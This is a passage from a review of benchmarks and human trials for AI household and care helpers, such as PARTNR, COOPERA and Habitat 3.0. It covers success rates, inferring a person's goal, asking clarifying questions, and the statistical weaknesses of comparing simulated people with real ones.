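| One model controls both agents | Must be found | Perfect | 74% | 2,298 |
| A separate model for each agent | Must be found | Perfect | 73% | 3,295 |
| A separate model for each agent | Must be found | Learned | 57% | 6,495 |
| A separate model for each agent | Estimated from camera images | Learned | 30% | 12,491 |

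Two agents with separate planners took 1.3 times as many steps as one agent alone. They often repeated each other's work or moved objects irrelevant to the task. Chang and colleagues conclude that knowing or inferring the partner's intent could make the pair faster. "Intent" here means the partner's plan, because both agents already know the goal.

But when one model controlled both agents, they needed only 9% fewer steps than a single agent working alone. Telling that model where the objects were reduced its steps by another 41%. Finding things takes much of the time in these houses, and a second agent helps little if the search isn't well organised.

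The 30% success rate comes from tests without privileged information, where the robot had to recognise objects from its cameras and use learned skills. The model often couldn't recover when it failed to pick something up or mistook a shelf for a table. These are serious problems for a household robot, but they aren't failures to understand what someone wants.

### Newer models

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. When the partners had separate planners and had to find objects, OpenAI's o3-mini had a success rate of 77%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. A version of Llama-70B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 reached 65%, compared with 71% for the ordinary Llama 3.0 model.

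The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o is hard to interpret. Each model completed as many tasks as it could in ten hours, but reliably distinguishing 77% from 73% would take roughly 900 tasks per model. Li and colleagues also define success as the share of individual decisions that succeed, whereas PARTNR defines it as the share of tasks fully completed. Yet their table repeats the 2024 results for Llama 3.1 unchanged, so the numbers may not match the definitions.

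The newest scores are higher. *Observe, Share, or Predict* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 83.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both had perfect physical skills and object recognition, so these figures should be compared with the 73% from 2024 rather than the 30%. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

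The study also looks at what an agent needs to know about its partner. In the original test, the robot could use what the simulated person saw. Szlatincsán and colleagues gave each agent only its own view, then added information whenever the two were in the same room. An agent could see what its partner was doing, such as carrying an apple, or the two could pool what they knew about where objects were. In half of the runs, agents also had to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2. Wasted effort is the share of actions that didn't advance the task.

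| Extra information | Success | Steps | Wasted effort | Success when asked to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38.2% | 75.2% |
| Object locations | 82.2% | 2,951 | 34.8% | 75.6% |
| Partner's current activity | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 27.5% | 80.0% |

Seeing the partner's activity reduced duplicated work, and sharing object locations shortened the search. But asking agents to predict their partner's next action lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons across four models. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may have left a job undone because it expected its partner to do it. The predictions were often wrong, and even the best model named the right type of action only about 35% of the time when it had to find the objects itself. Asking for predictions also made the prompt longer, which may explain part of the drop.

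In every run, the robot did more than half of the subtasks, but the simulated person usually finished last. This was because only the person could wash or fill things, and they often had to wait for an object to arrive first.

Letting the agents talk doesn't automatically solve these problems either. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) added messages between them. With Llama-3.1-70B, silent agents succeeded 73% of the time in 3,295 steps. Agents that discussed a strategy at the start and then worked silently took only 2,408 steps but succeeded 66% of the time. In one failure, an agent kept asking the other to put objects on the table and never picked any up itself.

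Zhou and colleagues had the model study such failures and write five general rules, including one about keeping accurate track of where things are. They then trained it on successful episodes, with explanations that referred to the rules. The trained agents succeeded 75% of the time in 2,527 steps. But with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they still succeeded less often than silent agents (57% compared with 62%).

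### What an instruction leaves to infer

A PARTNR robot told to "fill two cups and take them to the dining table" has to find the cups, leave the filling to the person and notice if the person has already taken one to the table. It may also have to interpret an ambiguous phrase. But it never has to work out whether the person wants cups or plates, so PARTNR, like Overcooked-AI, fails the first condition for a test of goal inference, despite its 100,000 different goals.

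Researchers could use PARTNR to test whether a robot can infer the goal by giving the instruction only to the simulated person. The checking programs would work unchanged, and the present version would provide a comparison with a robot that is told the goal. The simulated person would have to start with parts of the task that reveal the goal, and the score would have to count wasted effort, since a robot can currently move irrelevant objects without failing.

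*Situated Instruction Following* (2024) takes a smaller step in this direction, also in Habitat 3.0. The robot receives an instruction, such as a request for a cup, whose meaning depends on what the person does next. It has to interpret the words together with the person's movements, and sometimes has to follow the person to find out more.

### Five days with the same person

*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot no instruction. A language model plays a person with a job, habits and a personality. For each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the model chooses an intention that suits the person and the time of day, such as setting the dinner table, and divides it into tasks. The robot knows where everything is but not what the person intends or what they are like.

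In the easier version, each intention consists of three tasks that involve moving objects. The robot gets a video and a description of the first task and has to infer the other two. In the harder version, the person does five tasks, such as brushing their teeth, and the robot gets a video of the first but no description. It can then offer any object it predicts would help with the other four, such as a toothbrush.

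The robot first lists several possible intentions and uses a trained classifier to discard unlikely ones. It then does the same for the tasks that might follow from each remaining intention. When the day ends, the person tells the robot how well it helped, and the robot updates its description of the person and retrains its classifiers. This feedback makes the test more like the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied than like a basic assistance game.

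The table shows average F1 scores on the last day. They measure how well the robot's tasks match those the person needed, and any object of the right kind counts as a match.

| People and homes | Full method | Without inferring traits | Without using earlier activities | With a different AI model in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one home, 5 days | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.452 | 0.487 |
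| One person, a new home each day, 5 days | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| Three people in turn, one home, 9 days | 0.439 | 0.239 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| Three people in turn, three homes, 9 days | 0.344 | 0.206 | 0.299 | 0.310 |

Removing the robot's ability to infer people's traits made little difference when it worked with one person, but lowered its score by 40% or more when it worked with three. What the robot learned about one person transferred poorly to another. Earlier experience with the same person raised its score in an unfamiliar home from 0.269 to 0.465, while experience with other people raised its score with a new person only from 0.258 to 0.343.

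Llama models played both the person and the robot in the main experiment, so the robot may have guessed well partly because both had learned similar patterns of what people do at 6 p.m. The last column shows that scores were somewhat lower when a different model controlled the robot. Ma and colleagues also had real people supply the intentions and got similar results.

A robot told the person's true intention did best over several days, but it still had to guess the tasks, so it only partly counts as a helper that is told its goal. The score also measures whether the robot chose useful tasks, not whether the person finished sooner.

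### Asking before acting

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of simulated people and lets the robot ask about the person's general intention, the specific task, or both before it helps. The robot decides based on what it sees now and what it remembers from earlier days. In general, robots that could ask questions identified intentions and tasks better than robots that only watched. The benefit was clearer in the harder version, where watching alone remained unreliable.

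To discourage constant questions, they define

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Suppose a robot gives the right help 60% of the time without asking. If it asks a question every other hour and its accuracy rises to 80%, its utility falls from 0.60 to 0.53. To keep its utility at 0.60, its accuracy would have to reach 90%. The formula therefore penalizes questions heavily, especially when the robot already guesses fairly well. The penalty is also the same for asking "Are you making dinner?" as for asking which of several objects to bring, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

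A robot that learned when to ask questions through reinforcement learning was highly accurate and asked relatively few. One that decided when to ask from a few written examples was also accurate, but it asked more questions than any other. Its questions were mostly about the next task, and it remained worse at recognising the person's overall goal.

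## Trials with real people

In a human-in-the-loop trial, a real person controls one character in the simulation and the AI helper controls another. Most of the scores reported so far come from simulated people, because they cost little and can run without breaks. A trial with real people tests whether the helper is useful to someone it didn't train with, and whether the simulated person was a good substitute.

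Researchers have run trials with real people in most of the environments described above. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) added a trial for care robots. Participants sat in a wheelchair or lay in a bed that matched the simulated one, and used a virtual-reality headset to see the robot and move the simulated person's body. The researchers compared robots trained as in Assistive Gym with a revised version.

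| Environment | People | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | 60 | Played five kitchens with one of three agents |
| Watch-And-Help | 6, then 12 | The 6 worked alone; the 12 each played 7 or 8 games with three helpers |
| Online Watch-And-Help | 10 | Played alone or with one of three helpers, 40 games in all |
| Assistive VR Gym | 8 | Tried four tasks with two robots, each in two versions |
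| Habitat 3.0 | 30 | Played ten episodes alone and ten with each of two robots |
| PARTNR | 129 | Did household tasks alone, with another person or with an AI |
| Minecraft Building Assistance Game | 16 | Built the same house five times |

### What each player can see

A trial of goal inference has to hide the goal from the helper while the person being helped knows it throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each Minecraft player the house as a translucent blueprint over the building site, which the AI helpers couldn't see. They also had an experienced human player act as a helper without seeing the blueprint, so the expert's results show how helpful a skilled person can be with the same uncertainty about the goal. In PARTNR's trials with pairs of people, however, both players knew the task, so their results show how well people coordinate.

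Researchers who give participants a goal know the right answer, but the participants are then working towards something they didn't choose. Someone who would be annoyed to find the wrong glasses on their own dinner table may not care much in a game.

To compare real people with simulated ones, researchers also need to give both the same information. In Watch-And-Help, participants chose from a menu of the objects and actions available to the simulated Alice. In Habitat 3.0, people saw on-screen markers pointing towards the objects they had to move. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people received different information, so some of the difference in results could come from the screen.

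### Practice

People get faster as they learn the controls, so a useless helper can appear to speed them up. Suppose each person takes 200 steps in their first game and 180 in their second. If everyone plays alone first and with the helper second, a helper that does nothing will appear to give a speedup of 200/180 − 1, or 11%. If half the people play in the opposite order, both conditions average 190 steps and the false speedup disappears.

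In Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues gave people a short training session and then varied the order of the three conditions with a Latin square, a schedule in which each condition comes first, second and third equally often. No one played the same episode both with and without a robot, because people would do better the second time. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate a speedup for each episode, so they used a statistical model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between players and between homes.

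By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of their 16 participants a different house, which the participant built five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, the participant built once alone, once with a helper trained by imitation, once with the AssistanceZero helper and once with the human expert. The researchers balanced the order of these four rounds across participants.

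This design compares the same person building the same house, which removes two large sources of variation. But by the last round, participants had already built the house four times, so they may have made fewer false starts than someone building it for the first time. That would give the helper clearer evidence about the goal.

Practice can also favour one helper over another. In the care-robot trial, participants practised before each task, always with a robot running the revised version, so they could get used to the newer robots before comparing them with the old ones. Practising with both versions would have been fairer.

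### The person alone

PARTNR shows why a trial needs to measure what people can do without help. Chang and colleagues had people do its tasks alone, with another person controlling the robot, and with each of two AI helpers. One helper was Llama-3.1-70B, and the other was a much smaller model they had trained on the larger one's successful runs. The table gives the results, with speedups calculated from the average number of steps.

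| Who did the task | Success | Steps | Speedup | Share of work done by the robot | Steps before picking up the first object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | – | 2,459 |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 29% | 59% | 1,762 |
| Person and Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 4,268 | −29% | 16% | 2,624 |
| Person and smaller model | 92% | 3,443 | −12% | 26% | 2,165 |

People would have finished sooner without the smaller model (first row), even though they completed 92% of their tasks with it and it did a quarter of the work. The tasks themselves aren't the obstacle, since a second person made the work much faster (second row).

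Judging by the last column, the person and robot lost time after picking up their first object. With the smaller model, they picked it up about 300 steps sooner than a person alone, so the robot seems to have helped with the search. They then needed another 1,278 steps on average, compared with 588 for one person and 608 for two. The results don't show why. People may have had to wait for something the robot was carrying, or correct its mistakes. Useless actions alone don't explain the delay, because they made up 13% of the actions with the smaller model and 15% with two people, who were the fastest.

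The baseline should also come from comparable people. In Watch-And-Help, six people first did 30 tasks alone, with two people attempting each task. Puig and colleagues then recruited 12 people to do the same tasks with helpers, and calculated speedups against the first group's average. If the 12 happened to be faster than the six, every helper would look better than it was. This wouldn't affect the comparison between helpers, but it could make a helper that slowed people down look harmless.

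Carroll and colleagues didn't test anyone cooking alone in their Overcooked-AI trial, though one cook can make soup without a partner in four of the five kitchens. The trial therefore shows which agent was the best partner, but not whether any agent was better than no partner.

### Who knows which helper is which

People behave differently when they know they are working with an AI. Carroll and colleagues told their 60 online participants that their partner would be an AI, and many stopped trying to cook. They spent the game watching the agent or getting in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail.

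The researchers removed these games, along with some that were incomplete or in which the person did nothing, for a total of 41 out of at most 300. In the remaining games, the agent trained with a cloned person scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the agent from a population (p < .01). With the removed games included, its advantage over the self-play agent was no longer significant (p = .06).

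It is reasonable to remove games in which nobody was trying to make soup, but the researchers chose which games to remove by inspecting them afterwards, which can change the conclusion. It would be safer to define an unusable game in advance and have someone apply that definition without knowing which agent was playing.

In later trials, researchers told participants less about their helpers. Participants in the *NOPA* trial didn't know which of the three helpers they had. The Minecraft trial was also single-blind, meaning that the researchers knew which helper was which but the participants didn't. The participants weren't told whether the helpers differed, so they had less reason to rate the human expert higher just for being human.

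Each person in the Overcooked-AI trial played with only one agent. This prevents habits learned with one agent from affecting games with the next, but differences in skill between the groups can hide differences between the agents. In Habitat 3.0, everyone played in all three conditions. People took fewer steps on average with the faster robot than alone, and the difference was clear after allowing for variation between players and homes (p < .0001). That variation accounts for much of the width of the 95% confidence intervals for the average number of steps, which overlapped, at 1,021 to 1,533 alone and 763 to 1,147 with the faster robot.

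### Steps, actions and collisions

One of the two robots in Habitat 3.0 had trained with a single simulated person whose behavior was learned, and the other with three simulated people controlled by a planner. The table shows how each robot did with real people.

| Condition | Steps | Speedup | Objects moved by the robot | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,253 | – | – | – |
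| Robot trained with one learned partner | 937 | 34% | 36% | 12% |
| Robot trained with three planner partners | 1,015 | 23% | 44% | 13% |

The first robot saved more time, but someone who finds lifting painful might prefer the second, which carried more. The difference in steps was just short of statistical significance (p = .0533), so this trial doesn't firmly establish which robot was faster. Both robots bumped into the person in about one episode in eight. Collisions matter much more in a real home than in a simulation, but they affect the step count only if they cause a delay.

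Laidlaw and colleagues counted the blocks that each person placed and broke, then divided by the number that person needed alone. This puts skilled and unskilled players on the same scale. The count also measures effort more directly than time does, since a person can stand still for many steps while the helper works. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero helper than alone. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction, so it takes less evidence to reach significance than with the usual two-sided test.

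### What ratings add

After each game in Watch-And-Help, participants rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. Separate questions are useful because a helper can understand the goal and still get in the way. In this trial, the ratings agreed with the objective scores.

The Minecraft players rated overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The averages are below, with 90% confidence intervals.

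| Helper | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The AssistanceZero helper closed about 60% of the gap between the imitation-trained helper and the expert, though this figure is rough because the trial had only 16 participants. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and described the imitation-trained helper as not helpful at all.

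The expert, an experienced player who couldn't see the plan, scored 4.0, so a score of 5 may be unrealistic for any helper with the same information. But like the simulated tests, the trial didn't include a helper that was told the goal.

Ratings can also conflict with scores. In Jha and colleagues' Overcooked-AI trial, people liked the higher-scoring partner less.

### Robots trained with one size of body

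Testing the care robots with real people exposed failures that hadn't appeared in simulation. Each of the eight participants did 16 trials of 20 seconds. The table gives success rates for the original robots in simulation and for both versions with real people.

| Task | PR2, original, simulated | PR2, original, real | PR2, revised, real | Jaco, original, simulated | Jaco, original, real | Jaco, revised, real |
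|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

The two original robots had the same average in simulation, but the Jaco did far worse with real people. In one scratching trial, it moved its arm behind the wheelchair. During bathing, the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash.

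Erickson and colleagues had noticed such failures in early tests with members of their laboratory and traced them to the simulated bodies. The robots had trained with one male and one female body, which had fixed heights and never bent at the waist, while real people varied in height and leaned. The researchers therefore varied the simulated person's torso height over a range of 20 centimetres for each sex, tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees, and retrained the robots.

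The revised robots scored about the same as the originals in simulation, but the Jaco's average success rate with real people more than doubled, even though it got worse at feeding.

The revised robots still failed the bathing task every time by the official measure, which requires wiping at least 30% of the markers on the arm. But the average reward rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco, so the robots were closer to doing the job, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

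Participants agreed that the revised robots had helped them and disagreed that the originals had. They also rated the revised robots as safer and more comfortable, with p-values below .001 for all three comparisons. These values probably overstate the certainty, because the researchers must have counted several ratings from each person as separate evidence, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. With one pair of ratings per person, eight people can't produce a two-sided p-value below .0078 on the test used, even if all eight prefer the same version.

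The table also includes success rates of 42% and 45%, which is puzzling because eight people with one trial each can produce only multiples of 12.5%. The overall pattern is clear enough, but the exact figures for the revised robots may be unreliable.

### People work around bad helpers

In Watch-And-Help, the helper with a random goal succeeded more often with real people than with Alice, because the participants avoided the loops in which Alice got stuck. The helper itself was no better at helping, since Puig and colleagues gave it the same wrong goals in both cases.

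People adapt to the helper's mistakes, which is good for them but makes the mistakes harder to see. A trial succeeds partly because the person noticed the problem, worked out what the helper was trying to do and changed their own plan. Researchers who judge the helper by its success rate credit it with the person's work.

Carroll and colleagues think their results were weaker with real people than in simulation because people adapted to the agents. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. An agent that already adapts to its partner gains less from people's flexibility, so the difference between good and bad agents shrinks.

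In Habitat 3.0, one robot succeeded 51% of the time with unfamiliar simulated partners and another succeeded 72% of the time, but both succeeded in every episode with real people. When almost every game ends in success, a trial also needs to measure the person's effort, such as how many actions they took or how often they had to undo something. Comparing someone's first few games with a helper to their later ones would also show how much they had to learn.

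The participants in the care-robot trial were able-bodied, aged 19 to 24, and free to move their head, arms and upper body. The PR2 succeeded at feeding 77% of the time with a motionless simulated person and 100% of the time with the participants, perhaps because they leaned towards the spoon. People who need care may be less able to compensate like this, and those who can't lean forward would depend much more on the robot placing the spoon accurately.

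### When a trial finds no significant difference

Several of these papers compare real people with simulated ones, find no significant difference, and treat the simulated people as realistic. But a high p-value can also mean that the trial was too small to detect a difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none.

*NOPA* reports no significant difference between its helper's speedup with simulated and real people (p = .40), but the comparison used only ten pairs of results, one per episode. The observed difference was 0.87 times its standard error, so under a 95% confidence interval the true difference could be up to 3.6 times as large, or up to 1.6 times as large in the opposite direction. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as the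 typical variation between episodes.

Watch-And-Help's larger trial gives three such comparisons, each based on 30 tasks. The table shows, in standard errors, how far the combined reward with Alice differed from the reward with real people.

| Helper | Difference in standard errors | p |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a random goal | 2.36 | .03 |
| Planner with the inferred goal | 1.78 | .10 |
| Hybrid helper | 0.50 | .62 |

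Puig and colleagues conclude that working with Alice is generally comparable to working with real people, except with the random-goal helper. But all three differences have the same sign, and the second is not much smaller than the first. It seems at least as likely that real people did somewhat better with all three helpers, and that the trial could detect this clearly only for the worst one.

They also asked eight other people to watch videos and rate, from 1 to 5, how much the character behaved like a human. Characters controlled by people scored 3.72 on average and Alice scored 3.38, which again wasn't a significant difference (p = .19).

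The care-robot trial is the clearest example of how a significance test can miss differences between simulated and real people. Erickson and colleagues found no significant difference (p = .29) between the torso heights of their revised simulated people and those of their participants, although the simulated torsos ranged from 44 to 70 centimetres and the real ones only from 51 to 58. The test mainly detects whether one group is typically taller and is poor at detecting differences in how much heights vary, so the result doesn't show that the two groups matched. The wider range is probably an advantage for training, since a robot should be able to help people of all heights.

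To show that simulated people are close enough to real ones, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, such as 5% of the average number of steps, and then run enough games for the whole confidence interval of the difference to fit within that limit. None of these trials did this. Larger trials are possible, at least for programs that people can use online. Suh and colleagues' 2026 study of chatbots had 283 participants.

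### Do rankings carry over?

Tests with simulated people can still be useful if they rank helpers correctly, even when the scores are wrong. The Watch-And-Help and *NOPA* trials each tested three helpers, and in both, the helpers ranked the same with real people as in simulation.

This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Three helpers have only six possible orders, so a simulation that ranked them at random would match the real order one time in six. In both trials, one of the three helpers pursued a random goal, and almost any simulation would put that one last. It would then get the other two in the right order half the time by luck.

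The next table compares simulated and real results for pairs of helpers in three environments. The simulated partners in Habitat 3.0 are the mixed group of ten. Relative efficiency is speedup plus one.

| Measure | Helper | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0, relative efficiency | Trained with one learned partner | 106% | 134% |
| | Trained with three planner partners | 102% | 123% |
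| PARTNR, steps compared with working alone | Llama-3.1-70B | 31% more | 40% more |
| | Smaller model | 28% more | 13% more |
| Assistive VR Gym, success of the original version | PR2 | 46% | 50% |
| | Jaco | 46% | 16% |

Puig and colleagues point out that the Habitat 3.0 robots are in the same order in both columns. But the simulated difference of four percentage points is tiny compared with the variation between partners, so it was little reason to expect either order. The simulated success rates were a much clearer reason to expect the second robot to be more reliable, but both robots were equally reliable with real people.

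PARTNR's simulation correctly predicted that both AI helpers would slow people down, but it showed almost no difference between the two. Real people finished 19% sooner with the smaller model than with the larger one. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model responding 8.6 times as fast. A simulation that doesn't make the person wait for an answer would be unlikely to show this advantage.

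The ranking of methods can also change when they are tested with real people. Jha and colleagues' agents lost their lead when they played with people. In Ying and colleagues' household study, the helper that mentioned random objects also lost its lead. In *MindZero*'s trial, the small trained model and Gemini-3-Flash swapped ranks, though the difference was too small to mean much.

Carroll and colleagues found the same broad pattern in simulation and with real people, but the two sets of results came from slightly different agents. After the trial with people, they improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but didn't repeat the trial. Any gap between the two sets of scores would therefore partly reflect differences between the agents.

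Puig and colleagues recommend training helpers with simulated people, testing them on a large set of simulated tasks, and then checking the results with real people on a smaller, representative set. This works well for rejecting poor helpers, such as one that pursues a random goal. It is less reliable for choosing between two good helpers, because the difference between their simulated scores may be smaller than the simulation's error. In that case, it makes sense to focus the human trial on the helpers with the closest scores, and on the tasks where a real person is most likely to do something the simulated one never does.
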